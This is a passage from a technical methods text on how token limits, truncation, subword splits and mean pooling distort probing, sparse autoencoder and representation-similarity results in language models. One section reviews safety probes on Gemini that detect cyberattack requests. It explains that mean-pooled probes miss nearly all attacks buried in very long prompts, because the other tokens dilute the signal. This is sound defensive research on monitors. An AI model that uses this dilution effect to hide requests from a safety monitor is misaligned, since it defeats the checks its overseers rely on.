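Keeping both ends and dropping the middle preserves the question and the conclusion, but it joins passages that were never next to each other. If the first part ends with "The patient has no history of" and the second begins with "diabetes, and takes insulin daily", the joined text makes a false statement. Position numbers normally continue across the gap without a jump, so tokens on either side get closer positions than they had in the original text. A marker such as "[...]" at the join reduces the confusion, but it becomes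 part of the input.

Splitting a text into windows uses all of it, but the model processes each window separately, so a token's hidden state can't reflect text before its window. Dong and colleagues note that fixed windows can separate neighbouring sentences, and that overlapping windows are a simple remedy. For example, if 512-token windows start every 256 tokens, a researcher can keep all the hidden states from the first window and only those from the second half of each later window. Every token beyond the first window then has at least 256 tokens of context before it.

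Splitting documents into windows causes other problems for probes. If each window inherits its document's label, many windows will have a label that their text doesn't support. Long documents also have more influence on training because they produce more windows, unless the researcher gives each of those windows less weight. Windows from the same document must not be in both the training and test sets, for the same reason that Kirin had to split by pair.

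Excluding long texts avoids truncation but changes which texts the result applies to. Excluding truncated outputs can cause the same problem. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark for formatting errors in model-generated text, leaves out responses that reached a limit of 7,168 tokens. This removed about 12 to 13% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash and none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, so the models were scored on different sets of prompts. The limit would have removed 19.2% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the study dropped from its main comparison.

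The same difficulty arises in probing studies when two models' tokenisers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. If a text is too long for any of the models, dropping it for all of them keeps the sets equal but discards more data.

### Equal token limits and unequal amounts of text

A limit of 400 tokens sounds the same for everyone, but how much text it keeps depends on the language and the tokeniser. The numbers in this table are invented. They describe one short story in English and in a Farsi translation, under two tokenisers:

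| Version | Tokens in the whole story | Share kept with a limit of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| English, tokeniser A | 400 | 100% |
| English, tokeniser B | 500 | 80% |
| Farsi, tokeniser A | 1,600 | 25% |
| Farsi, tokeniser B | 640 | 62.5% |

With tokeniser A, a probe for whether the story ends happily would receive the ending in English but not in Farsi. A researcher could easily conclude that the model represents endings less well in Farsi. Comparing a model that uses tokeniser A with one that uses B would produce a similar false difference in either language.

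Gaps of this size are realistic. At the fertilities Altıntaş and colleagues measured, 400 tokens hold about 308 words of English or 81 of Farsi with GPT-2's tokeniser, and about 348 words of English or 261 of Farsi with multilingual BERT's. These counts are only a rough guide to lost content, because a translation rarely has the same number of words as the original.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the same token limit truncated text in different languages, though the text was generated by the models. The study gave 24 models requests for help with gaining or removing power, in eight languages, and capped every response at 5,000 tokens. The cap cut short 0.14% of the English responses, 1.30% of the Hindi and 5.37% of the Swahili.

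Fertility explains little of that gap. Two models, Nova 2 Lite and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, produced 843 of the 989 truncated Swahili responses, and without them the Swahili rate falls to 0.86%. Martorell and colleagues say the cap exists to stop rare responses that fall into repetition loops. An overall rate can be misleading, since the cap cut only 0.44% of responses across the whole study but 85% of Nova 2 Lite's responses in Swahili.

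Researchers can work around unequal limits by shortening the text before tokenising it. If they cut every document at the last complete word before 1,500 characters, two models receive the same text even if their tokenisers split it differently. The character limit has to be low enough that the text stays within each model's maximum length, even with the tokeniser that produces the most tokens per word. Otherwise automatic truncation cuts some texts again.

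Character limits are less fair between languages, since a Chinese text needs far fewer characters than its English translation. Word limits have a similar problem, because Turkish can express in one word what takes several in English, and Chinese does not put spaces between words. For translated texts, it is usually best to keep aligned passages, such as the first ten sentences of the original and their translations. The inputs then match in content but differ in their number of tokens, which affects any measure summed over tokens.

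### Probes fitted on short inputs

A maximum length also limits the range over which a researcher has tested a probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured how probes perform on longer inputs. They trained probes on hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The attacks in the training data were under 10,000 tokens long. To make long test prompts, they surrounded requests with whole code repositories, and the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

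| Probe | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention pooling | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention pooling, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention pooling in short windows, highest window counts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring token for each attention head | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |

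The mean fails because the other tokens in a long prompt dilute the harmful request's score. If a share q of the tokens belongs to the request and has an average score of a, and the rest has an average score of b, the probe's output is qa + (1 − q)b. For example, with invented average scores of 4 for a 200-token request and −1 for ordinary code, the request alone gets 4, but inside a prompt of 10,000 tokens the output is 0.02 × 4 − 0.98 = −0.9, and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. The 0.5% false alarm rate is then not evidence of a good probe, because the probe rarely flags any long prompt.

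Taking the highest-scoring window or token prevents this dilution but gives long texts more chances of a false alarm. If each of n windows independently sets off an alarm with probability p, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million and n is 900,000, that chance is 59%. Overlapping windows aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but the problem also occurs in practice. With 20 attention heads instead of the default 10, the probe in the last row raised false alarms on 82% of the long harmless prompts. The version that averages within windows of ten tokens did much better.

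Training on long inputs solved most of the problem too, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Part of the failure may also come from the decision threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set on validation data without long prompts. The repositories change the prompt's content as well as its length, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that content can matter more than length. They fitted a direction for factuality in Gemma 3 27B on short yes/no questions, then tested it at different points in long conversations. In a conversation about whether the model is conscious, true and false answers to general science questions stayed correctly separated throughout. For questions about the model's own consciousness, false answers came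 to score as more factual than true ones.

Only one of the two kinds of question drifted, which suggests that length alone was not responsible. Text clearly framed as a science-fiction story also had a much weaker effect than a conversation. A probe can therefore pass a test with long neutral filler and still fail in a long conversation about its subject, so test inputs need realistic content as well as realistic length.

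### Autoencoders and context length

Sequence length also matters for sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rebuild a hidden state from a few active features, chosen from thousands of learned directions. Researchers train them on sequences of a fixed length and often apply them to longer text. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active features rose from 50 to 55. This loss is mild compared with that of the probes for Gemini, perhaps because an autoencoder handles each token's state separately, with no average across tokens for longer text to dilute.

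Most of the change in reconstruction error seems to happen early in a text. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that, in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the error rises steeply from nearly zero over the first few tokens. It is almost flat after 100 tokens for autoencoders trained on attention outputs. Autoencoders trained on the layer's feed-forward outputs have an error that peaks around the tenth token and then slowly declines. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, also found later tokens harder to reconstruct, and suggests that the hidden states of later tokens contain more features.

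The very large hidden state of the first token complicates such comparisons. Researchers usually divide the reconstruction error by the total variance of the hidden states. The first token supplies one state in 128 if the sequences have 128 tokens, but only one in 2,048 if they have 2,048. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary variance per token is 1, of which the autoencoder misses 0.12, and that the first token adds 640 to the total for each sequence and is rebuilt perfectly. The reported error is roughly

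0.12 / (1 + 640/T)

This gives 0.02 for T = 128 and 0.09 for T = 2,048, although the autoencoder does equally well on ordinary tokens in both cases.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports this pattern in a published autoencoder for Pythia-160M, a small open model. Its total error rose from 0.024 at 128 tokens to 0.119 at 2,049, while the error outside the dominant direction fell slightly. Leaving out the first position doesn't always remove the effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share stayed at 99.7%. Delisle and Tan therefore also report the error with that direction removed.

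Published autoencoders for the same model can be trained with different context lengths. For the small Pythia models, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) lists releases with context lengths of 2,049 and 128 tokens, and one with no stated context length. Differences in their scores may partly be due to context length.

Some properties hardly depend on the training length. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders that learn how long each feature tends to stay active across tokens. When the training sequences grew from 32 to 512 tokens, the median persistence coefficient rose by about a quarter, from 0.122 to 0.151, but this increase is small compared with the spread between features at any one length.

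### A truncation audit

The audit starts by counting the tokens in every text before truncation. The researcher uses these counts to compute the truncation rate for each class, language and model, and for each combination of them that has enough texts. If two classes of equal size have truncation rates r₀ and r₁, a probe could reach an accuracy of ½ + |r₁ − r₀| / 2 just by detecting whether a text was cut. The researcher can also train a classifier whose only input is whether the text was cut, and compare its accuracy with the probe's.

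The next step is to count identical token sequences before and after truncation, and to note how many have different labels. In Kirin's data the counts would be 34 and 649. For paired texts, it also helps to record the position of the first token that differs between the two, because a limit that cuts the end has to lie beyond that position. Reading about 20 truncated texts with their labels is the best check on whether the evidence for the label is still there.

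A simple bound then shows how much truncation could matter. Let r be the truncation rate, and let A_cut be the probe's accuracy on the truncated texts. If the same probe had received those texts whole and reached an accuracy of A_whole on them, the overall accuracy would have changed by

r × (A_whole − A_cut)

If the probe stays the same, truncating a fraction r of the inputs can change its accuracy by at most r, because its accuracy on those inputs lies between 0 and 1. A truncation rate of 2% therefore cannot explain a ten-point difference in that probe's accuracy between two groups.

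A tighter estimate replaces the unknown A_whole with the accuracy on texts short enough to stay whole. This estimate equals the truncation rate times the gap in outcomes between truncated and complete items. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, used it for generated answers that a limit had cut, with the pass rate as the outcome. The estimate was below 0.04 in 35 of 36 cases and 0.10 in the other.

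For Kirin's version 2, treating the 649 identical pairs as the affected items gives 0.081 × (0.615 − 0) = 0.050, which matches the five-point difference between 56.5% and 61.5%. For probe inputs in general, the product is only an estimate, because long texts may be harder than short ones even when they are not truncated, so the limit of r is safer to use.

Both calculations assume a fixed probe. If truncation also shortened the training texts, training on the full texts would have given the probe different weights, which could change its predictions even for short texts. A large bound, or many truncated training texts, is therefore a reason to retrain and test the probe with a longer limit or keeping the other end of the text.

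## Reading the state of a word that is split into several tokens

Many studies need one vector per word. For example, a probe that predicts whether a noun names an animal needs one vector for "cat" and another for "salamander". But a word that the tokeniser splits into three pieces has three states at every layer, so the researcher must choose one or combine them.

The tokens of a split word often mean nothing by themselves. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokeniser splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

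Researchers usually take the first piece's state, the last piece's state or the average. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021) lists further options, such as joining the last two states end to end, or a weighted sum of the first and last states with a learned weight. Attention pooling works for the pieces of a word too:

h_word = Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(v · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(v · hₖ)

where v is a vector that training adjusts. *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (2023) argues that a plain average is a poor choice because some pieces are more informative than others. Weights based on how rare each piece is would address this, but which piece matters also depends on the task, and a learned v can adapt to that.

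In probing, however, v becomes part of the probe, which can then learn to pick out the piece that reveals the label, such as a suffix. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that the model itself has combined the pieces.

### What each piece's state can contain

Given the same preceding text, a causal model computes the same state at "n" for every word that starts with that token, so the state can't reflect how the word actually continues. But the preceding text can make the rest of the word predictable. Feucht and colleagues note that after "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already represent the Eiffel Tower. A probe that succeeds on first tokens may be reading a prediction of the rest of the word.

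Only the last piece's state can include information from all the other pieces. An average over k pieces gives that state a weight of 1/k, so for "northeastern", which has four pieces, three quarters of the average comes from states computed before the word was complete. For a single-token word, the first state, the last state and the average are all the same vector. Averaging therefore changes only the vectors of split words, which is a problem if one class has more split words than another.

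In a bidirectional model such as RoBERTa, every piece can draw on the whole word, so the choice should matter less. *Transition-based Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing with Contextual Embeddings* (2022) found only a small difference when classifying words from RoBERTa's hidden states. Accuracy was 76.9% with one "head" token per word and 77.3% with the average of the word's tokens.

### The unmarked end of a word

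Most tokenisers for generative models attach the space before a word to the word's first token. A token therefore shows whether it starts a word, but not whether it ends one. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, illustrate this with "I was a mat in France" and "I was a matron in France". GPT-2's tokeniser turns "mat" into one token and "matron" into "mat" and "ron", so the two inputs are identical up to and including "mat".

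Oh and Schuler study the probabilities that models assign to words. Multiplying the token probabilities makes "matron" at most as probable as "mat", even though "matron" fits the sentence far better, because the product for "mat" leaves out the probability that the word stops there. Their correction moves the probability of the following space into the word:

P(mat␣ | I was a␣) = P(␣mat | I was a) × P(␣ | I was a mat) / P(␣ | I was a)

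Here ␣ by itself means that the next token starts with a space.

The same ambiguity should affect hidden states, although the paper doesn't test this. In a causal model, the state at "mat" is the same in both sentences, up to rounding, and in this context the model gives "ron" a high probability as the next token. A researcher who takes that state as the representation of a floor mat may get one that reflects "matron" more than "mat". Restricting the study to single-token words doesn't help, because "mat" is a single-token word.

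The next token usually shows whether the word has ended, but the state at that token also reflects the token's own identity. One compromise is to put the same token, such as a comma, after every word and read the state there as a second measurement. In a bidirectional model, the state at "mat" can already include information from the tokens after it.

Capital letters can also change the split. Feucht and colleagues report that Llama 2's tokeniser splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. The safest approach is to show the model every word in the same case and in the same position in a fixed sentence.

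### Which piece to use

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) measured how well clusters of hidden states match human categories, and compared results for the first token, the last token, the average over the word and the average over the whole sentence. Averaging over the word gave the most consistent scores across conditions. This doesn't show that it is the most accurate choice, since a method can be consistent and still be affected every time by the number of tokens in the word.

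*Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether the sum of two pieces' states resembles the state of the whole word. The result is also relevant to averaging, since the average is half the sum. In Aya and Gemma 2, the sum resembled the whole word's state even when the model had processed each piece separately, but in Llama and Llama 3.1 it did so only when the model had processed both pieces together. Researchers should therefore average states from a run on the complete word rather than from separate runs on its pieces.

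*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) instead uses the last piece when it probes for a word's dictionary form and its inflection, because earlier work found word meaning there. That reasoning is strongest for causal models, but the study also applies the rule to BERT and DeBERTa, where the last piece has no more access to the word than the other pieces do. Also, if a tokeniser splits off "ed", a probe for inflection can detect the past tense from the last piece's identity alone. A probe on the input embeddings of the same pieces would show how much of the accuracy comes from this.

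One of the 19 methods in *PoolBench* (2026) represents a whole passage by averaging the hidden states of only the last token of each word. This gives every word the same weight, however many tokens it has. The benchmark calls this "root subword pooling", although in English the last token is often a suffix and not the root.

For a claim about whole words in a causal model, the last piece is the most sensible default, because it is the only piece whose state can reflect the complete word. If averaging the states of all the pieces gives a different answer, the finding depends on the pooling method.

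### How models combine the pieces

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each probe used the hidden state at one position to predict either the token there or a token one to three places earlier. They tested the probes on Wikipedia articles containing 80,606 multi-token words. At the last tokens of these words, the probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell sharply in the early layers. Other tokens did not show this pattern.

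Feucht and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model replaces information about the pieces with a representation of the word. But the probes were trained on ordinary text, so they could also fail at last pieces because the information is still there in another form. The drop is also an unreliable sign of a word. When Feucht and colleagues used it to find word-like units in Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences they recovered from Llama 2 were multi-token words or names, compared with 5% from Llama 3, and they missed the vast majority of such words in both models.

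When probing, researchers therefore need to choose the layer and the piece together. A probe for spelling may work at the last piece in the first layers but fail a few layers later, where a probe for meaning starts to work.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested a more extreme case, in which the model receives every word as single characters. They took the hidden state at each character and used the model's output matrix to find the five vocabulary tokens it pointed to most strongly. The recovery score is the share of the text's usual tokens that appear in any of these lists:

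R = |T ∩ P| / |T|

where T is the set of usual tokens and P the set of tokens in the lists. The table gives the range over four question-answering benchmarks, with each recovery score taken from the model's best layer.

| Model | Accuracy lost with characters | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.5 to 7.8 points | 95.7 to 96.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.3 to 9.1 points | 59.4 to 75.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8 to 35.8 points | 57.7 to 73.6% |

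A token counts as recovered even if it appears at the wrong place in the text, but a stricter version limited to the word's own characters gave slightly lower scores and the same overall pattern. Recovery alone doesn't explain how much accuracy a model loses, because Qwen and Llama have almost the same recovery scores but Llama loses many times more accuracy on some benchmarks.

To test whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them. For each usual token they took its output vector w and changed the states at its characters to

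h ← h − (h · w)w

If w has length one, this removes exactly the part of h along w. They applied the change from a chosen layer through the last. Starting in the early layers reduced accuracy substantially, while starting late had little effect. In Qwen and Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, but removing them there still greatly reduced accuracy.

This is good evidence that the models use word-level information. However, starting the edits earlier also changes more layers, and Yang and colleagues report no control that removes a random direction of the same size, so some of the damage may come from the editing itself. In a second experiment, they stopped the characters of a word from attending to one another in the first five layers. Recovery scores fell in all three models, which supports their account.

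### The same text with a different split

A tokeniser normally splits a word in one way, but its vocabulary allows many others. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "revolution", which can be one token or the four tokens "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". Switching between these versions changes the tokens the model receives but not the text.

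Steger and colleagues measured how far such splits move the hidden states of a Llama model with one billion parameters. They scaled each state to length one and averaged the distance between the usual split and 50 random alternatives for each word. The appendix describes the sample as the 1,000 most frequent English words, while the main text gives the 10,000 most frequent tokens. For vectors of length one, the straight-line distance is directly related to cosine similarity:

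d = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

It is 0 for identical directions and about 1.41 for perpendicular ones.

Fine-tuning on randomly split text reduced the distances, especially in the deeper layers, but ordinary fine-tuning on a word-puzzle dataset did not. How much a split changes the hidden states therefore depends partly on the training data. Frequent words are also an unusual test, because they are rarely split in the training data, whereas many rare words always are.

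The effect on answers depended on the task. After ordinary fine-tuning, random splits lowered accuracy on the word puzzles, which ask about letters, by 29.8 points from 94.0%. Without fine-tuning, a Llama model with eight billion parameters lost 6.8 points on easy science questions and 1.9 points on questions about everyday physical tasks. Searching for harmful splits lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the puzzles to 6.1%, so particular splits can have large effects even when average results are good.

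Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TOKDRIFT*, studied program code, where adding a space can change the tokens without changing what the program does. For example, a space after the full stop in ".factorial" changes the tokens from ".factor" and "ial" to "." and " factorial". They compared Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's hidden states for the two versions at the last token of each changed stretch. Cosine similarity was almost 0 at the input, rose in the middle layers and fell again at the output.

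Two spacing rules remained low even in the middle layers: a space inside empty brackets, and a space between a closing bracket and a full stop. In Li and colleagues' counts of code on GitHub, these forms were also the rarest relative to the originals, at 0.14% or less. The model may have had little chance to learn that they are equivalent to the originals.

TokDrift doesn't isolate the effect of tokenisation, because its rewrites also change the text by adding spaces or renaming variables, for example from "sortedLst" to "sorted_lst". Its comparison between two kinds of renaming comes closer. The correctness of Qwen's output flipped in 10.57% of cases when the renaming changed how the tokeniser split the name, and in 6.58% when it didn't. The similarities between hidden states also need a baseline, since unrelated tokens can have similar states in the middle layers of many models.

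### Syllables, rhymes and the number of tokens

Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, probed the last token's state for information about how words sound. In one experiment, the probe decided whether two words rhyme, where chance accuracy is 50%. Putting slashes between the letters, so that "boy" becomes "b/o/y", raised accuracy from 66.2% to 79.1% in GPT-2 at 60% of its depth, and from 79.8% to 85.1% in Llama 3.1 8B at 20%. A different split can therefore make a property easier to read from the state, although the slashes also change the text itself.

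A second experiment compared words whose token boundaries match their syllable boundaries with words whose token boundaries don't. It measured mismatch as the share of possible split points where the two differ. For "musical", the syllables are mu-si-cal and the tokens are "mus" and "ical". These differ at three of the six possible split points, so the mismatch is 0.5.

Probes trained to predict syllable counts did better on the matching words. In Llama 3.1 8B at 20% of its depth, they explained 94% of the variation in syllable counts for matching words and 78% for the others. Liao and Shi conclude that poor alignment weakens a model's knowledge of sound. But if a word's token boundaries are exactly its syllable boundaries, it has as many tokens as syllables, so a probe that only detects the number of tokens would get every matching word right.

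BERT's results suggest that this happened at least once. At the input layer, before any attention, the probe predicted 99.9% of the variation for matching words. BERT's tokeniser normally ends each input with the same special token. If the probe read that token, the vector it received differed between words only because of the token's position, which depends on the number of tokens. GPT-Neo, which also adds learned position vectors, reached 94.5% at the input. The Llama and Mistral models, which add no position vectors there, stayed below 20%. GPT-2 doesn't fit this explanation, because it reached only 2.7% even though it has learned position vectors.

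Liao and Shi ran controls with random vectors and with random labels, and the probes failed on both, as they should. Neither control shows whether the probes relied on token count, which is present in the real states and related to the real labels. The two groups of words also differed in other ways; for example, the mismatched words had more relatives in other languages.

Tokenisation can affect a model's answers too. In *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, Haslett (2025) asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 about Chinese characters. Many characters contain a semantic radical, a part that hints at the meaning, and those with the same radical often begin with the same token because their byte codes begin alike. Where tokens and radicals did not match, the models' judgements were systematically distorted. The models were also less accurate for characters with a single token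 than for those with several. Because this evidence comes only from the models' answers, it can't show in which layers the distortion arises.

### How much the middle layers repair

Evidence from hidden states supports the view that models partly compensate for changes in how text is split. Word-level information appears in the hidden states of models that receive only characters, and the hidden states of original and rewritten code are more similar in the middle layers than at the input. But Llama 3.2 3B still loses over 30 points when it receives characters, and in TokDrift's plots of the middle layer, the changes in hidden states form distinct groups according to the rewriting rule. These plots suggest that a probe could often tell the rules apart, though they don't measure how well it would do.

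These findings are compatible, because two states can be very similar and still differ in a way that a probe can read. If their cosine similarity is 0.95, the part of one state that is perpendicular to the other has a length of

√(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31

times that state's own length. If splitting a word usually moves its state in the same direction, a linear probe needs much less than that. The repair may be good enough for the model to answer correctly while the number of pieces remains easy to detect. A researcher should therefore assume that a probe can detect the split until a control shows otherwise.

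### Rare words in one class

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether hidden states separate plants from tools, and collects 1,000 names of each. The plants include many rare words such as "agrimony", while most of the tools are common words such as "hammer". These invented figures show how the tokeniser splits them:

| Tokens in the word | Plants | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 600 |
| 2 | 400 | 300 |
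| 3 or more | 400 | 100 |

A classifier that sees only the number of tokens would guess "tool" for one token and "plant" for two or more. It would be right for 600 tools and 800 plants, which is 70% of the words. With classes of equal size, the best possible accuracy from token count alone is

½ Σₖ max(p₁(k), p₀(k))

where p₁(k) and p₀(k) are the shares of each class with k tokens.

If the probe scores 74%, most of its advantage over chance could come from detecting which words are split. It can do this, for example, because the last piece of a split word has no leading space, unlike most single-token words. In a model with learned position vectors, if every word follows the same text, such as "This is a", the position of the word's last piece also gives its exact number of tokens.

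### Controls for word splits

The first control is the classifier above, whose only input is the number of tokens. The researcher trains it on the same words as the probe and tests it on the same held-out words. A second version can add whether the last token starts with a space. Comparing the probe's accuracy with these baselines is more informative than comparing it with 50%, but the difference does not exactly measure how much the model represents the category, because the probe may combine information about the category with information about tokenisation.

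Using only single-token words removes the need to choose a piece and the variation in token count. In the example, it leaves 200 plant words and 600 tool words, so always guessing "tool" would score 75%. The researcher should draw equal numbers from each class or average the accuracies of the two classes. Results from single-token words apply mainly to common words, and a word that is one token for one model may be several for another.

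Matching on token count keeps some of the split words. For each count, the researcher keeps all the words from the class that has fewer and an equal number from the other class. In the example, this leaves 200 words per class with one token, 300 with two and 100 with three or more, so 600 of the 1,000 words in each class remain. Among the words with three or more tokens, the exact counts should match too. Token count alone then predicts the class with 50% accuracy.

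The probe needs retraining on the matched words. If it learned from the full set to label split words as plants, it will make errors on the matched set even if the hidden states also separate the categories by meaning. Matching on token count doesn't remove every effect of rarity, so the two classes should also have similar word frequencies within each count.

The most direct test is to split the same words differently. The researcher gives the model "hammer" as several tokens from its vocabulary and checks whether the probe's output moves towards "plant". The code has to pass the token IDs to the model directly, because running the text through the tokeniser again would restore the usual split. It should also check that the new tokens decode to exactly the same text.

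Unusual splits can cause errors for other reasons, so the direction of the errors helps identify the cause. If the probe's predictions for re-split tools move towards "plant" while those for re-split plants stay where they are, the probe probably relies on the split. If predictions for both classes move towards the middle, the unfamiliar tokens may have made the category harder to represent.

The method of drawing alternative splits also matters. A popular method randomly skips some of the tokeniser's merges, but the skipping rate doesn't reliably predict the number of extra pieces. When Steger and colleagues tested one sentence with Llama 3's tokeniser, skipping 10% of merges added 0.75 splits on average, and skipping 50% added 22.4. Researchers can treat both classes the same way by first choosing the number of pieces, then drawing at random from all the valid splits with that number.

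## Averaging over tokens and separating content from length

To get one vector for a whole text, researchers often average the hidden states of all its tokens, then compare texts by the cosine similarity of their averages. The number of tokens in each text affects this similarity even when the masks, limits and word splits are all correct.

### Why averages of longer texts look more alike

Hidden states from the same layer tend to share a common direction, so even unrelated tokens have a positive cosine similarity. Researchers call this anisotropy. A simple model of it treats each token's state as a fixed vector plus noise:

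hᵢ = μ + σεᵢ

Here μ is the shared vector, the same for every text, and each of the d entries of εᵢ is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging n tokens leaves μ unchanged but partly cancels the noise. The noise's squared length falls from about σ²d to about σ²d/n, so its length shrinks by a factor of about √n.

Now take two texts of m and n tokens with no content in common. In a space with thousands of dimensions, their noise terms are nearly perpendicular to each other and to μ, so the dot product of the two averages is about ‖μ‖². Their squared lengths are about ‖μ‖² + σ²d/m and ‖μ‖² + σ²d/n. Dividing the dot product by the lengths gives the formula that Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, published in May 2026:

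E[cos] ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), with ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖²

With ‖μ‖ = 10, σ = 1 and d = 4,096, ρ is 40.96. Two 50-token inputs then have an expected cosine of 1 / (1 + 40.96/50) = 0.55. The expected cosine rises to 0.71 for two 100-token inputs and 0.83 for two 200-token inputs. The token vectors are random, so the whole increase comes from length.

### Python, English and the length ratio

Mitra and Kumar looked for this effect in 164 programming problems, each with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They ran the solutions through three versions of CodeLlama and through Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, and averaged the similarities over the middle layers. Their main measure, "Python proximity", is a language's similarity to Python minus its average similarity to the other languages in the set.

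Each problem's length ratio, its smallest token count divided by its largest, alone explained 52 to 75% of the variance in Python proximity, depending on the model. The depth of the programs' syntax trees and the share of tokens in common explained almost none of the rest.

They found a weaker relationship in natural language. In Mistral 7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity for 442 English–French sentence pairs, and 33% for 428 English–German pairs. When they replaced cosine similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), another similarity score, the length ratio explained less than 1% of the variance for both language pairs.

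Mitra and Kumar also repeated the Python analysis for CodeLlama 7B with CKA. The three predictors together explained 13% of the variance, down from 72%, and the standardised coefficient of the length ratio changed from +0.86 to −0.37. They conclude that Python and English seemed to be privileged reference points for other languages only because their texts take fewer tokens.

### Compact text should look less similar

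Mitra and Kumar's formula implies that compact tokenisation lowers the similarity to Python, contrary to their claim that it raises the similarity. Suppose a Python solution has 100 tokens and the Java and Go solutions have 200 each, with ρ = 40.96 as before. The expected cosine is 0.77 between Python and Java, and 0.83 between Java and Go. Python looks further away because averaging over fewer tokens leaves more noise.

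The positive coefficient fits the formula. As the Python solution grows from 100 tokens to 200, its disadvantage shrinks from 0.06 to zero, so Python proximity rises with the length ratio. But the coefficient describes how proximity varies from problem to problem, not whether Python is closer than other languages on average. A change in its sign therefore cannot turn Python from a "hub" into an "outlier", although the paper suggests it can. If Python does come out closer on average, its length disadvantage would have weakened that result.

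The length ratio is also the wrong variable for testing the formula, because the formula depends on each text's own length. In Mitra and Kumar's synthetic experiment, one input always has 100 tokens and the other has between 100 and 333. The expected cosine is 0.71 when the lengths are equal and 0.79 when the ratio is 0.3, so similarity falls as the ratio rises, which is the opposite of the trend in the code data. A regression with 1/m and 1/n as separate predictors would be a better test.

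Some of the correlation may also come from content. If a problem takes one line in Python and a ten-line loop in Java, the length ratio is low, but the two programs also work differently. Syntax depth and shared tokens capture only part of such differences.

### How strong the shared direction has to be

Mitra and Kumar's model assumes that ‖μ‖ is much larger than σ√d, the typical length of the noise in one token's state. In their synthetic experiment, ‖μ‖ is 10 and σ√d is 64, so this assumption does not hold. The expected cosine between two tokens' states would be 1 / (1 + 40.96) = 0.02, while the paper describes values above 0.5 as common in language models.

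If the condition held, length would hardly matter. With ‖μ‖ = 640, the expected cosine is 0.9998 between two 50-token texts and 0.99995 between two 200-token texts. With ‖μ‖ = 64, which gives an expected cosine of 0.5 between two single tokens, the corresponding values are 0.98 and 0.995. Length most affects the cosine between two texts of equal length when their number of tokens is close to ρ. The effect fades when the shared direction is much stronger or much weaker than it is at that point.

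The paper treats ρ as a measure of anisotropy, although by its own definition ρ falls as anisotropy rises. Averaging also showed almost no length effect in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Mitra and Kumar attribute this to CLIP's weak anisotropy and a small ρ, but by their definition weak anisotropy means a large ρ.

A length effect of only 0.015 in cosine can explain most of the variance if the pairs differ little in other ways, so it is worth reporting the size of the effect in cosine units alongside R², the share of variance explained.

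### Tokens of one text are not independent

The formula also assumes that the tokens of a text have nothing in common except μ. Real tokens share a topic and a style, and they draw on one another through attention. A slightly better model adds a vector t that is the same for all tokens of one text but differs between unrelated texts:

hᵢ = μ + t + σεᵢ

Averaging doesn't shrink t. In the table, ‖μ‖ is still 10 and the total variation is the same as before, but t accounts for 5% of that variation. "Same content" means that both texts have the same t, as a text and its perfect translation might.

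| Tokens in each text | Original model | Unrelated texts | Same content | Same content, μ subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Because this shared part is small, the cosine of unrelated texts stays low and would not exceed 0.33 however long the texts were. Length still affects the cosine of texts with the same content, because averaging over more tokens leaves less noise to hide what they share.

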